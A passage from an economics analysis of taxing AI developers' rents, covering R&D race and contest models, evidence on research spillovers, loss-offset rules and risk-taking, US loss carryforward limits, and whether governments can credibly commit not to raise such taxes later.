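Ostertag, also writing for ITIF, opposes a compute tax and warns of slower productivity growth and investment moving abroad. The first warning doesn't apply to a tax on pure profit, but the second could, because companies care how much of their rent they keep. Ostertag also questions whether governments need the money, arguing that AI is unlikely to cause mass unemployment and that labor's share of income would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. If Ostertag is right, the case for any new AI tax is weaker, but a rent tax would still do less damage than a compute tax because it would collect little unless AI companies became very profitable.

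Supporters of token taxes rank the dangers differently. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, rate the risk to innovation as low for a token tax and high for both a compute tax and a higher corporation tax. They would exempt AI services that businesses buy for their own production, which would address much of ITIF's complaint about small companies. Their ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and the corporation tax they rate is the ordinary kind, which falls on normal returns as well as rent.

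### Paying for research directly

A government worried about losing inventions could tax the winners and use the money to support research. In the example of the ten companies, the $450 million in tax from the winner would cover $45 million of the cost of each attempt. Each company would then spend $55 million of its own money for a one-in-ten chance of $550 million, and would break even on average, as it did without the tax.

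Charles Jones objects that governments can subsidize only the innovation they can identify. Walmart changed how Americans shop, yet it reported no spending on research and development in 2018. In 2012, only 15 percent of American workers worked at companies that reported any. Delmotte (2022), in *Tax Subsidies*, adds that a subsidy favors particular investments before much is known about their cost or their value to society. Profit, by contrast, comes after customers have decided what an invention is worth to them.

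Both objections are weaker for companies that train large AI models, because most of their research spending goes to chips, electricity and researchers' salaries, which a tax authority can count. They are stronger for a company that finds a better way to run a hospital with someone else's model, because its main contribution may be an idea about how to organize the work, which a research subsidy would probably not cover.

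## The case that rivals overspend on a prize and a tax can correct it

Companies chasing the same invention may do too much research, even though governments subsidize research on the view that companies would otherwise do too little. When one company improves its odds of getting there first, it worsens its rivals' odds, and it has no reason to take their loss into account. Economists call such a competition a **contest**, in which all the rivals spend resources to raise their chances of winning a **prize**, the difference in payoff between winning and losing. If much of the spending only moves the prize from one company to another, the waste prevented by a tax that shrinks the prize could be worth more than the inventions lost.

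### Races to be first

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled a race in which each company pays for its research at the start. A company that spends more is likely to finish sooner, but nobody knows exactly when anyone will succeed. The first to succeed wins a prize worth V and the others get nothing. If a company succeeds at a rate of h a year, its rivals succeed at a combined rate of a, and the interest rate is r, the company's chance of the prize is worth this much today, before subtracting what it spends:

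Vh / (a + h + r)

If two companies compete for a $1 billion prize, each succeeds at a rate of 20 percent a year and the interest rate is 10 percent, each company's chance is worth $400 million. If one of them raises its rate to 30 percent, its chance becomes worth $500 million and its rival's falls to $333 million. The first company would pay up to $100 million for that improvement, but $67 million of its gain comes from the rival. The two companies together gain only $33 million, because the invention arrives after two years on average instead of two and a half.

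Whether this leads to too much research depends on what the invention is worth to everybody else. If customers benefit too, and the invention is worth $3 billion in total, having it sooner is worth $100 million to society, exactly what it is worth to the company. If the total is higher, the company has too little reason to hurry. It has too much reason to hurry when the invention's total value is below

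V(1 + a/r)

How quickly rivals would produce the invention matters because people gain little from getting it slightly earlier. If rivals would need only six months on average, the threshold rises from three times the prize to 21 times. Nordhaus estimates that innovators keep 2.2 percent of the value they create, which would make the average invention worth about 45 times what they earn from it, above both thresholds. An AI company's invention could fall below the threshold if the company expected to keep far more of the value and its rivals were only months behind.

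Loury set aside the benefits to customers and found that in a race with a fixed number of companies, each one spends more than would be best for all of them together. He also found that too many companies enter if anyone can. As more join, each spends less, but the first success still comes sooner.

That last detail depends on when companies pay. Lee and Wilde (1980), in a paper also titled *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that companies pay for research year by year until one wins, and found that each company spends more when it has more rivals. A crowded race tends to end sooner, so a company can spend heavily each year without expecting to do it for long. Both kinds of waste remain in their model. AI developers have a mix of committed and ongoing costs. A company can stop paying for research staff when a project ends, but Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent of the computing contracts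 that Tully counted.

Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that an industry can spend too much on research in total and still make too little progress, because companies pay separately for the same discoveries. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) builds on their models to study competition between AI developers.

In practice, the loser of a race usually earns something. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (2012) allows for patents that protect the winner imperfectly, so the loser can earn money by imitation. If the winner makes $1.2 billion and the loser $300 million, they are competing for the $900 million difference. A tax that took $100 million from each would leave that difference unchanged, and would slow the race only if it deterred a firm from entering.

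### How a tax changes a contest

The American economist Gordon Tullock described a simpler contest in 1980, one that leaves out timing. Each company's chance of winning is its share of everything the companies spend. If a company spends x and its rivals spend y between them, its expected profit from competing for a prize of R is

R × x/(x + y) − x

One more dollar raises the company's chance of winning by y/(x + y)², so the company keeps spending until R × y/(x + y)² has fallen to one. With n equal companies, y is (n − 1)x and the total is nx. Each company therefore spends

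x = (n − 1)R/n²

Three companies competing for a $900 million prize spend $200 million each. Each has a one-in-three chance of winning, worth $300 million, and so expects to make $100 million. If all three halved their spending, their chances would stay the same and each would expect to make $200 million. But if only one company halved its spending, it would expect to make only $80 million.

If the government takes half of the prize and allows no deduction for spending, the companies compete for $450 million, and each spends $100 million.

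If the companies can deduct everything they spend, and the losers get refunds, a tax at rate t changes expected profit to

(1 − t)[R × x/(x + y) − x]

By Brown's reasoning, each company still spends $200 million, so neutrality protects wasteful spending just as well as useful spending.

Many real taxes lie between these two, because only the winner has a profit from which to deduct its costs. Each company then spends

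(n − 1)(1 − t)R / [n² − (2n − 1)t]

which is about $138 million in the example.

The table shows where the $900 million goes in each case. The last row shows a different tax, under which companies owe one dollar for every dollar they spend on the contest and nothing on the prize.

| Tax (figures in $ million) | Each company spends | All three spend | Government collects | Each company expects to gain |
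|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 600 | 0 | 100 |
| 50% of the prize, no deductions | 100 | 300 | 450 | 50 |
| 50% of profit, only the winner deducts | 138 | 415 | 381 | 35 |
| 50% of profit, full deduction and refunds | 200 | 600 | 150 | 50 |
| 100% of spending | 100 | 300 | 300 | 100 |

A tax on profit slows this contest only to the extent that it changes investors' decisions, so a government can't promise investors a neutral tax and also expect it to reduce overspending. A tax that reduces overspending will also stop some useful projects that have no rivals, as a tax on revenue would.

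Deductions can also leave the companies worse off. Each expects to gain $35 million when only the winner can deduct its costs, compared with $50 million when nobody can. The deduction encourages every company to spend more, and because they all do, none improves its chance of winning.

The tax on spending costs the companies nothing, because they halve what they spend on the contest, pay the other half to the government, and still expect $100 million. The government collects $300 million that the companies would otherwise have spent trying to beat one another. In *Taxation of rent-seeking activities*, Glazer and Konrad (1999) analyzed taxes on both profit and spending in contests for political favors. They showed when a tax doesn't reduce effort, as in the row with full deductions, and when it raises revenue without reducing companies' profits, as in the last row.

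Glazer and Konrad also considered contests that the highest spender is certain to win. Equal rivals in such a contest on average spend as much in total as the prize is worth, so they expect no profit even without a tax. A tax that took half the prize and allowed no deductions would halve their spending without reducing their expected profit. A profit tax with full deductions and refunds would leave their spending unchanged and raise no revenue on average.

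These results reverse the usual ranking of AI taxes, in which a levy on an input such as computing power does more harm than a tax on rent. The reversal depends on the assumption that extra spending only changes who wins. That assumption may be fair for lobbying but is a poor one for spending on computing power that makes a model more useful to its customers.

Even a tax with full refunds affects a contest if founders put in unpaid work. Suppose each company's founders must do work that they value at $60 million and can't deduct. Without a tax, three companies enter, because each expects to make $100 million. A 50 percent tax with full deductions lowers that to $50 million, less than the work is worth to them, so one company stays out. The remaining two spend $225 million each, and total spending falls from $600 million to $450 million. The tax slows the contest by making founders' work less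 worthwhile, which is exactly the effect that Watson and Muresianu fear.

In a race that produces something valuable, the right tax depends on how much of the value goes to others. In the earlier example of two companies racing for $1 billion, if the invention is worth $2 billion in total, having it sooner is worth $67 million to society and $100 million to the company that speeds up. A tax of one third of the prize, without deductions, would reduce the company's gain to $67 million, equal to society's. If the invention were worth more than $3 billion, the company would need a subsidy instead.

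### Stolen business and shared knowledge

Economists have tried to measure which of these cases is more common. A company's research can hurt other companies by taking their customers, an effect called business stealing, or help them by giving them ideas to build on. The two effects are hard to separate because a company's rivals often use similar technology.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the effects of shared knowledge and business stealing by measuring how close companies are in technology and in the market. Two companies are close in technology if they patent the same kinds of invention, and close in the market if they sell the same kinds of product. Companies can be close in one and not the other. In data on American companies, the effect of shared knowledge clearly outweighed that of business stealing,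 and the gross return to society from research was at least twice the return to the company that paid for it.

*Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) repeated the analysis with 1,985 companies and data through 2015. A company's market value relative to its assets was about 3 percent higher when companies working on similar technology had 10 percent more accumulated research, and about 0.8 percent lower when its competitors had 10 percent more.

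Lucking and colleagues used such estimates to calculate that one more dollar of accumulated research returns 13.6 cents a year to the company and 57.7 cents to the economy. Only about 3.5 of the company's 13.6 cents are additional output. The other 10.1 cents, roughly three quarters of its return, are sales taken from competitors. This business stealing supports the first half of the case for a tax. But the same dollar also raises other companies' output by 54.2 cents, because they learn from the research. On these figures, companies do too little research despite the business stealing.

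The calculation assumes that half of the value competitors lose is lost sales and half is lower prices. If all of it were lost sales, the company's return would be about 24 percent, still less than half of society's.

A more serious doubt is about cause and effect, because a promising new technology can raise every company's value and research spending at once. To address this, Lucking and colleagues looked at research that companies did because their tax credits changed. The estimated benefit of shared knowledge to market value then fell by two thirds, to 1 percent for each 10 percent more research, barely larger than the harm from competitors. But the estimated effect on other companies' output did not fall, and the estimate of society's return is based on output.

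Some evidence also suggests that companies race. A 10 percent increase in competitors' accumulated research was associated with a 5.4 percent increase in a company's research spending relative to its sales. This fits Lee and Wilde's model better than Loury's, in which companies spend less when their rivals do more. The link was absent before 1995 and grew stronger afterward. It may partly reflect competitors responding to the same opportunities, which weakens it as evidence of a race.

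Later work suggests a smaller gap between society's return on research and the company's own. The standard method treats knowledge that passes between companies as free, but companies often pay for it through licenses. When Arqué-Castells and Spulber (2022) added data on such deals in *Measuring the Private and Social Returns to R&D*, the gap shrank. In the University of Groningen's account of the study, Arqué-Castells says that trade in technology explains about 10 percent of the revenue of the listed American companies in the sample, and asks whether governments have pushed pro-innovation policies too far. The smaller gap is a reason for smaller subsidies, but it doesn't justify a tax on research, which would need evidence that companies' own return exceeds society's.

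None of these studies measured a race between a few companies for one enormous prize. They average over listed companies in many industries, most of which compete for customers year after year. The leading AI developers could differ from that average by overspending, especially if each is spending to make discoveries that its rivals would soon make anyway. Their research could also benefit others more than the average company's does. Bloom and colleagues found that small companies' research benefits others less because small companies tend to work in technological niches, which the leading AI developers do not.

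New estimates based on share prices in 2026, during the AI boom, could make AI research look more beneficial to competitors than it is. In the decade around the dot-com boom of 1997 to 2001, the apparent benefit of shared knowledge to market value was 48 percent larger than at other times, and the apparent harm from competitors was 38 percent smaller. Lucking and colleagues attribute this to investors' enthusiasm for companies that did a lot of research.

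### Taxing income that comes at others' expense

A tax can help by moving effort from activities that mainly take wealth from other people to activities that create it. Prettner (2020), in *Can taxes raise output and reduce inequality*, presents a model in which people can either produce things or lobby for a larger share of what others produce. Higher taxes make lobbying less rewarding, so people spend more of their effort on production and output per person rises. The result requires lobbying to be entirely unproductive, an assumption that does not fit AI research.

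Contests can also make taxes more harmful. *Rent seeking and the excess burden of taxation* (2014) studies people who compete for a prize and also earn taxable income. Under fairly ordinary assumptions about how they value their free time, the contest raises the excess burden of the tax, which is the harm the tax does beyond the money it collects. A government that collected more tax on ordinary income in response to widespread wasteful contests could therefore add to the waste.

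The tax authority usually can't tell productive income from rent-seeking income. A trader's salary may come partly from directing money to good companies and partly from beating other traders to a price by a fraction of a second. In *Optimal Taxation with Rent-Seeking*, Scheuer and Rothschild ask how a government should tax income when it sees only the total. The textbook answer, named after economist Arthur Pigou, is a tax equal to the harm done to others. If every dollar a person gains from rent-seeking takes 40 cents from others, the tax would be 40 percent.

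Scheuer and Rothschild show that this answer is usually wrong, even at incomes that come entirely from rent-seeking. If rent-seekers mostly take from one another, a tax that leads some of them to do less makes rent-seeking more profitable for the rest, which attracts people who had been doing productive work. The best correction is then smaller than Pigou's. If rent-seekers mostly take from productive workers, a tax makes productive work pay better and draws people into it, so the best correction is larger.

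The model is about personal income, but the reasoning also applies to companies. Developers racing for the same customers take business mainly from one another, like the rent-seekers in the first case. If a tax led one of them to slow down, the others would have a better chance of winning, and investors might move money to them from more useful projects. A tax equal to the full loss that each developer causes its rivals would then be too high.

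Benjamin Lockwood, Charles Nathanson and Glen Weyl applied similar ideas to career choice in *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent* (2017). The estimates they collected suggest that some highly paid professions, such as finance and law, leave others worse off on balance, while some lower-paid ones, such as teaching, create more value than they are paid for. High taxes on the rich make pay matter less in choosing a career, so more talented people would follow their interests into professions like teaching. But the benefit is small in their model, because an income tax treats equally paid people the same whether their work helps or harms others. Separate taxes and subsidies for each profession would do much more good.

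A tax on AI companies alone would be a targeted tax of that kind, with the same weakness that Lockwood and colleagues acknowledge in theirs. The right rate depends on how much each activity takes from others and how much it gives them, and estimates of both are very uncertain. For AI developers, an error could lead a government to tax research it should subsidize, or the reverse, as well as to set the wrong rate. Lucking and colleagues' average figures would support a subsidy for AI research, but a tax would be appropriate if developers were in a close race for a prize that captured most of an invention's value.

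## Whether the tax shares losses as well as gains

The arguments for and against taxing rent differ most over how the tax treats companies that fail. Brown's tax pays them the government's share of their losses, while most real taxes pay them little or nothing. **Loss offset** is tax relief for losses, given as a refund or as a deduction from other profits. *Proportional Income Taxation and Risk-Taking* (Domar and Musgrave, 1944) argued that a tax with full loss offset can even lead investors to take more risk.

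### How a tax can encourage risk

Suppose an investor puts $100 into a venture that will either gain $40 or lose $20. A 50 percent tax with full loss offset cuts the gain to $20 and the loss to $10. The investor can restore the original prospects by putting in $200, which will either gain $80 or lose $40 before tax, and gain $40 or lose $20 after tax. The investor then bears the same risk as without the tax, but the total risk, including the government's share, has doubled. At a tax rate of t, the investor restores the original prospects by dividing the original stake by 1 − t.

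Jan Mossin (1968) and Joseph Stiglitz, in *The Effects of Income, Wealth, and Capital Gains Taxation on Risk-Taking* (1969), qualified this result. An ordinary income tax also taxes the safe return, meaning the interest savers could have earned without risk. An investor with $1,000 of savings and a safe return of 4 percent loses $20 to a 50 percent tax whatever happens to the venture. People often take less risk when they are poorer, so the investor may not double the stake, and could in some cases reduce it. A tax on rent exempts the safe return, which removes the $20 loss. Domar and Musgrave's arithmetic therefore fits a rent tax better than the income tax they were writing about.

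The argument also depends on investors being able to buy more of the same venture on the same terms. They usually can with shares on a stock exchange, but a start-up with one good idea can't carry it out twice. The government does collect part of the value of such an idea, but it collects much less than it seems to when the gains are only a reward for bearing risk. *Taxation and Risk Taking* (Kaplow 1994) showed that a tax on all investment returns is equivalent to a tax on the safe return alone, once the government adjusts its own investments. Taxing the risky part gives the government a stake in the ventures, much as if it had bought shares, and taxpayers bear the risk of that stake.

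### Taxing successes without relief for failures

A venture that costs $100 million and has a 10 percent chance of returning $1.5 billion, and otherwise returns nothing, has an expected gain of $50 million, ignoring interest. A 50 percent tax that refunds half of any loss reduces the expected gain to $25 million. If the tax gives no relief for losses, investors have a 10 percent chance of gaining $700 million after tax and a 90 percent chance of losing $100 million, an expected loss of $20 million. Investors in a safe project that turns $100 million into $150 million keep a gain of $25 million under either tax.

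The table adds a project with an even chance of returning $300 million or nothing. All three projects cost $100 million and return $150 million on average.

| Project (figures in $ million, 50% tax) | Expected gain after tax, with refunds | Expected gain after tax, no relief | Expected tax, no relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to return 150 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 50% chance of 300 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| 10% chance of 1,500 | 25 | −20 | 70 |

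The last column behaves like the price of a call option, which is the right to buy something later at a price fixed now. The holder gains if the market price ends up above the fixed price and can ignore the option otherwise. A tax without relief for losses gives the government a similar claim. It receives half of whatever the project brings in above its cost, and nothing if the project brings in less. With greater uncertainty, the government collects more in good outcomes and no less in bad ones, so its claim becomes more valuable at the investors' expense. Richard Green and Eli Talmor applied this idea to corporate taxes in 1985.

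The penalty also exists at lower rates. At the American corporate tax rate of 21 percent, a tax without loss relief takes 59 percent of the long-shot venture's expected gain, compared with 21 percent of the safe project's. The venture is still worth starting at that rate, but it stops being worthwhile at about 36 percent.

Companies can reduce the penalty by combining projects. If one company runs ten of the long-shot ventures and their chances are independent, it can deduct the cost of the failures from the receipts of any success. It would expect to keep about $76 million, whereas ten separate companies would together expect to lose $200 million. But there is a 35 percent chance that all ten fail, in which case the company gets no tax relief. A company with another $1 billion of taxable profit could deduct the cost of every failure and would expect to keep the full $250 million.

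### Evidence from established companies

Two studies test whether companies take less risk when they can't share losses with the government. *Taxation and Corporate Risk-Taking* (Langenmayr and Lester, 2017) uses 84,222 yearly observations of listed companies in the United States and 16 Western European countries from 1998 to 2009. It measures risk by how much a company's return on its assets varied over three years, compared with the average for its industry and country.

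The countries differed in how long companies could carry losses back or forward. A carryback lets a company deduct a loss from earlier profits and get a refund of tax it has already paid, while a carryforward lets it deduct the loss from any later profits. An extra year of carryback was associated with 11.6 percent more risk-taking, and an extra year of carryforward with only 2.4 percent more. The difference makes sense because a carryback pays out immediately, whether or not the company makes money again.

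Countries with generous loss rules may differ in other ways, so Langenmayr and Lester also looked at changes in the rules. After Germany and the Netherlands shortened the period in which companies could use losses, risk-taking by companies there fell by 23 percent relative to similar companies elsewhere. Longer carryforwards in four other countries seemed to raise risk-taking by 14 percent, but that result disappeared when the companies were matched differently. Spain provides a cleaner comparison. In 2011 it stopped companies with revenue above €20 million from using old losses to cancel more than 75 percent of their taxable profit. Companies just above the threshold then took less risk than companies just below it, a difference that had not appeared in the three previous years.

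*Sharing Risk with the Government* (Ljungqvist, Zhang and Zuo, 2015) studied tax rates instead. It followed 8,046 American companies through 113 changes in state corporate tax rates between 1990 and 2011, comparing each company with others in its industry whose home states had not changed their rates. The average tax increase, 1.36 percentage points, reduced the volatility of companies' earnings by 2.6 percent over three years and 4.8 percent over six. Tax cuts had no clear effect, except at companies with little debt. Ljungqvist and colleagues suggest that lenders prevent companies with more debt from taking more risk, since lenders lose money if a gamble fails but gain little if it succeeds.

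Tax increases reduced volatility more in states with stricter loss rules, as the theory predicts. In states with no carryback and at most ten years of carryforward, each percentage point of extra tax reduced volatility by 2.6 or 3.3 percent, depending on the measure. In more generous states the reduction was 1.0 or 0.4 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant on only one measure.

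The studies disagree about companies that can use their losses. Langenmayr and Lester find that these companies take more risk where tax rates are higher, as Domar and Musgrave predicted, while Ljungqvist and colleagues find little response. Ljungqvist and colleagues' result is probably more reliable, because they compare companies within one country before and after a tax change. Little response is also what we would expect from large companies whose shareholders already spread their risks across many investments and have little need for the government to share losses.

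Neither study shows that companies did less research. Ljungqvist and colleagues found no change in spending on research or equipment after a tax increase. Companies mainly cut risk by holding inventory for less time. One to three years later, their sales also became less sensitive to their research spending, which may mean they had chosen safer projects, but the statistical evidence for this is weak. Selling inventory faster makes a company's earnings less volatile, but it is little evidence of whether the company would still attempt to train a new kind of AI model.

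### Evidence from people starting businesses

Under a progressive income tax, a founder who succeeds also pays a high rate on the gains, while one who fails saves tax at a low rate on the losses. Gentry and Hubbard (2005), in *"Success Taxes," Entrepreneurial Entry, and Innovation*, measured the gap between these two rates for American households from 1979 to 1993, using 53,151 observations. About 3.2 percent of the employees in their sample became self-employed each year. Their estimates imply that narrowing the gap by five percentage points would raise that share to about 4.1 percent.

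Gentry and Hubbard also asked whether the tax especially discouraged innovators. People who already worked in technical occupations or industries responded about as strongly as everyone else. People who moved into self-employment in a technical industry seemed unaffected, but those figures leave out anyone the tax had already deterred. The sample also includes people who open restaurants, and few people in it were raising venture capital.

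In *Taxes and Entrepreneurial Activity*, Cullen and Gordon (2002) point out that American founders can leave a business unincorporated in its early years and deduct its losses from a salary or other personal income. If the business succeeds, they can incorporate it and pay the corporate rate. When personal rates are higher than corporate rates, the government covers a larger share of the losses than it takes of the gains, which subsidizes risk-taking.

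Cullen and Gordon tested this on tax returns from the 1960s to the early 1990s, counting people as entrepreneurs if their business losses exceeded 10 percent of their wages. In their simplest model, a cut of five percentage points in all personal tax rates would reduce entrepreneurship by 30 percent, since losses would save less tax. Letting people with little other income get full relief for their losses would sharply increase entrepreneurship. Other forecasts depend heavily on how much founders dislike risk. Cutting the lowest corporate rate from 15 to 10 percent would more than double entrepreneurship if founders don't mind risk, but would reduce it if they do, because the government would then share less of the risk.

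Despite their differences, both studies suggest that the treatment of losses matters as well as the tax rate. The workaround that Cullen and Gordon describe is of little use to an AI developer that needs billions of dollars from outside investors, because such a company generally incorporates early and can then no longer pass its losses on to its owners.

### American loss rules and AI companies

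American companies can carry recent losses forward indefinitely but, with few exceptions, can't carry them back. Under the statute (GovInfo, *Net operating loss deduction*), these losses can offset at most 80 percent of a later year's taxable income. Bloomberg Tax notes that the large tax act of 2025 left the main rules in place. The government pays no interest on losses while a company waits to use them.

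These rules favor conglomerates. If Alphabet spends $10 billion on a model that fails, it can deduct the cost from its advertising profits and save $2.1 billion in federal tax right away. An independent developer with no other profit saves nothing at first. If it becomes profitable five years later, the same $2.1 billion is worth about $1.3 billion in today's money at a 10 percent discount rate. If it earns $10 billion that year, it can deduct only $8 billion and owes $420 million in tax, although it has made no profit overall. A developer that never becomes profitable never receives any tax relief for the loss.

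Selling a failed company to a profitable one that can use its losses is only a partial solution, because Congress restricted this to stop companies from buying others for their tax losses. Under the law reproduced in Tax Notes' *Sec. 382 Limitation on net operating loss carryforwards and certain built-in losses*, a company that changes hands can use only a limited amount of its old losses each year. The limit is the company's value at the time of the change multiplied by a long-term interest rate. CLA's *How the TCJA is Reshaping Tax Strategies for Venture Backed Companies* explains that raising money can also trigger the limit, because funding rounds count toward the change in ownership. The limit generally applies once the large shareholders' combined stake has shifted by more than 50 percent.

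TECNA, a trade group for technology councils, complains that the limit can make start-ups' losses almost worthless, which is plausible for small companies. At an interest rate of 3.5 percent, a start-up worth $200 million could use $7 million of old losses a year, so it would need more than 14 years to use $100 million. The limit hardly affects a developer that succeeds. OpenAI, at the $1.25 trillion valuation it was seeking, could use almost $44 billion a year, about twice its entire reported loss for 2025. But the limit removes nearly all the relief from a developer that fails. A buyer that paid $1 billion for a developer with $20 billion of losses could use only $35 million a year and would need more than 500 years to use them all.

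Developers can avoid part of the problem by renting computing power. Microsoft can deduct the cost of chips from its large profits, and competition may lead cloud companies to pass some of the saving on to OpenAI and Anthropic through lower rental prices. The developers still bear salaries and other research costs themselves.

A new rent tax could widen or narrow the gap between developers and conglomerates, depending on which profits it covers. Suppose it takes 50 percent of rent from all of a company's activities and pays no refunds. Alphabet, if it earns enough rent elsewhere, would save $5 billion in tax on the failed $10 billion model, while an independent developer would save nothing. Developers would have a reason to sell themselves to conglomerates early, because the buyer could deduct any losses after the sale. If the tax covered only profits from AI, Alphabet could not deduct the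 loss from its advertising profits, and neither company would save tax on a failed model. That would be fairer but would discourage risky projects at both companies.

### Why governments seldom pay refunds

Refunds would remove most of these problems, but they are expensive. Langenmayr and Lester cite figures showing that American companies reported $418 billion of losses in 2002, while profitable companies reported $676 billion of income. Refunding every loss at the rate at which profits were taxed would have cost 62 percent of what the tax raised, before any credits. The lasting cost would be smaller, since companies would otherwise have deducted some of those losses from later profits. Graham and Kim, in *The Effects of the Length of the Tax-Loss Carryback Period*, estimated that even extending the American carryback from two years to five would give companies $19 billion for 2008 and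 $34 billion for 2009.

Refunds also encourage false claims. At a 50 percent rate, an owner who invents $1 million of expenses receives $500,000 from the government, even if the business has no revenue. Under a carryforward, invented expenses save the owner nothing until the business makes a profit. The gain from a false claim grows with the tax rate, so refunds are riskiest under the near-100 percent rates that Korinek and Lockwood consider.

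A government may also not want to encourage more risk-taking. The Congressional Research Service's *P.L. 115-97* (2018) says that ending carrybacks could discourage innovation, but adds that investors may already be taking enough risk in a very strong boom. Many people would describe AI investment in 2026 as such a boom. If developers are overspending on a race, refunds for losses would help pay for the excess.

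Australia came close to adopting refunds in May 2010, when the government proposed a 40 percent Resource Super Profits Tax on mining. Companies would have carried their costs forward with interest at the rate on long-term government bonds, about 6 percent, and the government would have refunded 40 percent of any losses left when a project closed. The interest rate was low because the refund was guaranteed, as in Bond and Devereux's design.

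Mining companies objected that a return of 7 percent is hardly a super profit, and that neither they nor their banks would put much value on a refund decades away. They paid for a national advertising campaign against the tax. Kevin Rudd lost the prime ministership in June, in the middle of the dispute, and Julia Gillard's new government agreed on a replacement tax with BHP Billiton, Rio Tinto and Xstrata. The new tax covered only iron ore and coal, had an effective rate of 22.5 percent, and paid interest at seven percentage points above the bond rate, but it gave no refunds. Parliament repealed it in 2014. The three companies probably gave up little by losing the refunds, because they could deduct their losses from the profits of other mines. Smaller companies with a single risky project had more to lose and took no part in the negotiations.

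A higher interest rate can compensate for missing refunds when most projects succeed, as established mines often do, but it works badly for projects that will probably fail. The venture with a one-in-ten chance would have to deduct $1,000 million when it succeeded, ten times what it spent, to make up for the refunds it would have received after failing. No government is likely to offer that, and the right multiple would differ for every project.

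A government can refund the tax value of losses if it wants the activity enough. Norway began doing this for oil companies' exploration losses in 2005, so that newcomers could compete with companies that already had profits to deduct such losses from.

### Evidence still missing

Existing studies examine changes of a few percentage points in tax rates or a few years in loss periods, mostly at companies that already make money. The best test for AI would combine a high tax rate with a refund for losses, open only to research companies below a certain size. Researchers could compare companies just above and below the threshold, as Langenmayr and Lester did in Spain, and count the risky projects each group started instead of measuring swings in their earnings. If companies that could get refunds started many more risky projects, the critics would be right that taxing only the winners discourages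 invention. If the two groups behaved alike, either the expected rents were high enough to make the projects worth funding despite the tax, or investors didn't trust the refund. Interviews or the companies' share prices might help show which.

It would also help to know what odds investors saw before they backed today's leading developers, because a venture with a large enough expected gain is worth backing even if the tax gives no relief for losses. Internal forecasts from early funding rounds could show how large the expected gains were, but companies rarely publish them, and failed companies' forecasts are especially hard to find.

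## Whether a government can be trusted not to raise the tax later

Brown's tax leaves an investment unchanged only if the government taxes the receipts at the same rate it used to relieve the costs, and the receipts can come years after the costs. Suppose a company spends $100 million under a 25 percent tax with full relief, so its investors bear $75 million of the cost. The project then brings in receipts worth $130 million. At 25 percent, the investors keep $97.5 million and gain $22.5 million. If the government has raised the rate to 60 percent by then, they keep $52 million and lose $23 million.

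A steady 60 percent tax would have left the investors a gain of $12 million, because the government would also have paid 60 percent of the cost. The damage comes from the change in the rate, so a low tax today doesn't reassure investors who expect a high one later. A 50 percent chance of the increase is just enough to turn the average result into a loss.

### Why the promise is hard to keep

Once a company has built a data center, it will keep running it under the 60 percent tax, because $52 million is better than nothing. A government short of money can therefore raise the rate without losing the data center. Investors can foresee this before they build. Economists call this problem **time inconsistency**, meaning that the best policy for a government to promise today is not the one it will want to carry out later.

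Kydland and Prescott (1977) made the general argument in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. A government that can bind itself considers how its later policy will affect people's earlier decisions, but one that chooses again when the time comes ignores this effect because those decisions have already been made. Kydland and Prescott use patents as an example. Once someone has invented a product, the efficient policy is to refuse a patent and let anyone make it, but few people recommend this because inventors would expect the refusal and have less reason to invent.

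Fischer (1980), *Dynamic inconsistency, cooperation and the benevolent dissembling government*, models taxes on savings, and Chari (1988), *Time Consistency and Optimal Policy Design*, works through a simple version. People can spend their money now or save it, and suppose every $100 they save grows to $130. The government needs revenue and can tax savings or wages, but taxing wages makes people work less. If it can commit to a tax rate in advance, it takes 23 percent of the $130, which leaves savers with $100, just enough to make them willing to save.

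If the government instead decides after people have saved, it takes the whole $130, because the money has already been saved and every dollar it takes allows a lower tax on wages. People foresee this and save nothing. The government then has to raise all its revenue from wages, and everyone is worse off. This happens even though the government in the model wants only what is best for its citizens and they predict its behavior correctly.

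### When reputation is enough

Real governments don't take everything, partly because they will want people to invest again. Chari shows that a government with no known final year can sometimes keep its promise for this reason alone. Suppose a project like the $130 million one pays out every year, and a 25 percent rent tax collects $7.5 million from each. The government would collect an extra $45.5 million by taxing one year's receipts at 60 percent. If investors never trusted it again, it would lose $7.5 million a year from then on. At an interest rate of 4 percent, those lost payments are worth $187.5 million today, so the government does better by keeping its promise.

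A government that expects to lose the next election might discount the future at 20 percent. The lost revenue would then be worth only $37.5 million to it, so it would break the promise. Concern for its reputation also fails to restrain a government when the profits arrive all at once. If one year's receipts were ten times the usual size, the extra revenue would be $455 million, and even the patient government would take it. AI could produce such a year if one developer got far ahead of the others. But AI chips need to be replaced much sooner than a mine or an oil field, so a government that scared off investors would notice the loss fairly soon.

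Chari adds that reputation works in these models only because investors would lose their trust suddenly, even after a small breach. As long as the government keeps its promise, nobody sees how investors would have reacted to a breach, so past data can't show how strong the deterrent is.

Aguiar, Amador and Gopinath (2009), in *Investment Cycles and Sovereign Debt Overhang*, model a government that taxes foreign investors, wants to protect its citizens from bad years, can't commit to its future policies, and is less patient than the financial markets. In the model, investment in the country stays permanently below the best level, and the shortfall is larger in recessions than in booms. Aguiar and Amador (2011) find that political turnover also slows the growth of capital.

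For AI investors, the equivalent of a recession would be a future in which AI companies earn enormous profits by replacing workers. Pressure for a heavy tax would then be greatest just when the investment had paid off. Investors who expect this would discount their best outcomes the most, much as they would under a tax on profits that gave no relief for losses.

The evidence for these models comes mostly from countries with a history of broken promises. *Expropriation Dynamics* (Aguiar, Amador and Gopinath, 2009) plots two measures of expropriation and political risk in Argentina against its national income from 1984 to 2007, to illustrate growth and policy changing together. The plot doesn't show which caused the other, and investors may trust the United States much more.

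### Taxes meant to happen only once

A **capital levy** is a one-time tax on wealth or capital that already exists. In theory it is the least harmful tax. If nobody expected it and everybody believes it will never be repeated, it can't change any investment, because it falls only on investments already made. By this argument, a surprise levy on the rise in AI companies' value up to 2026 would not undo any of the research behind that rise.

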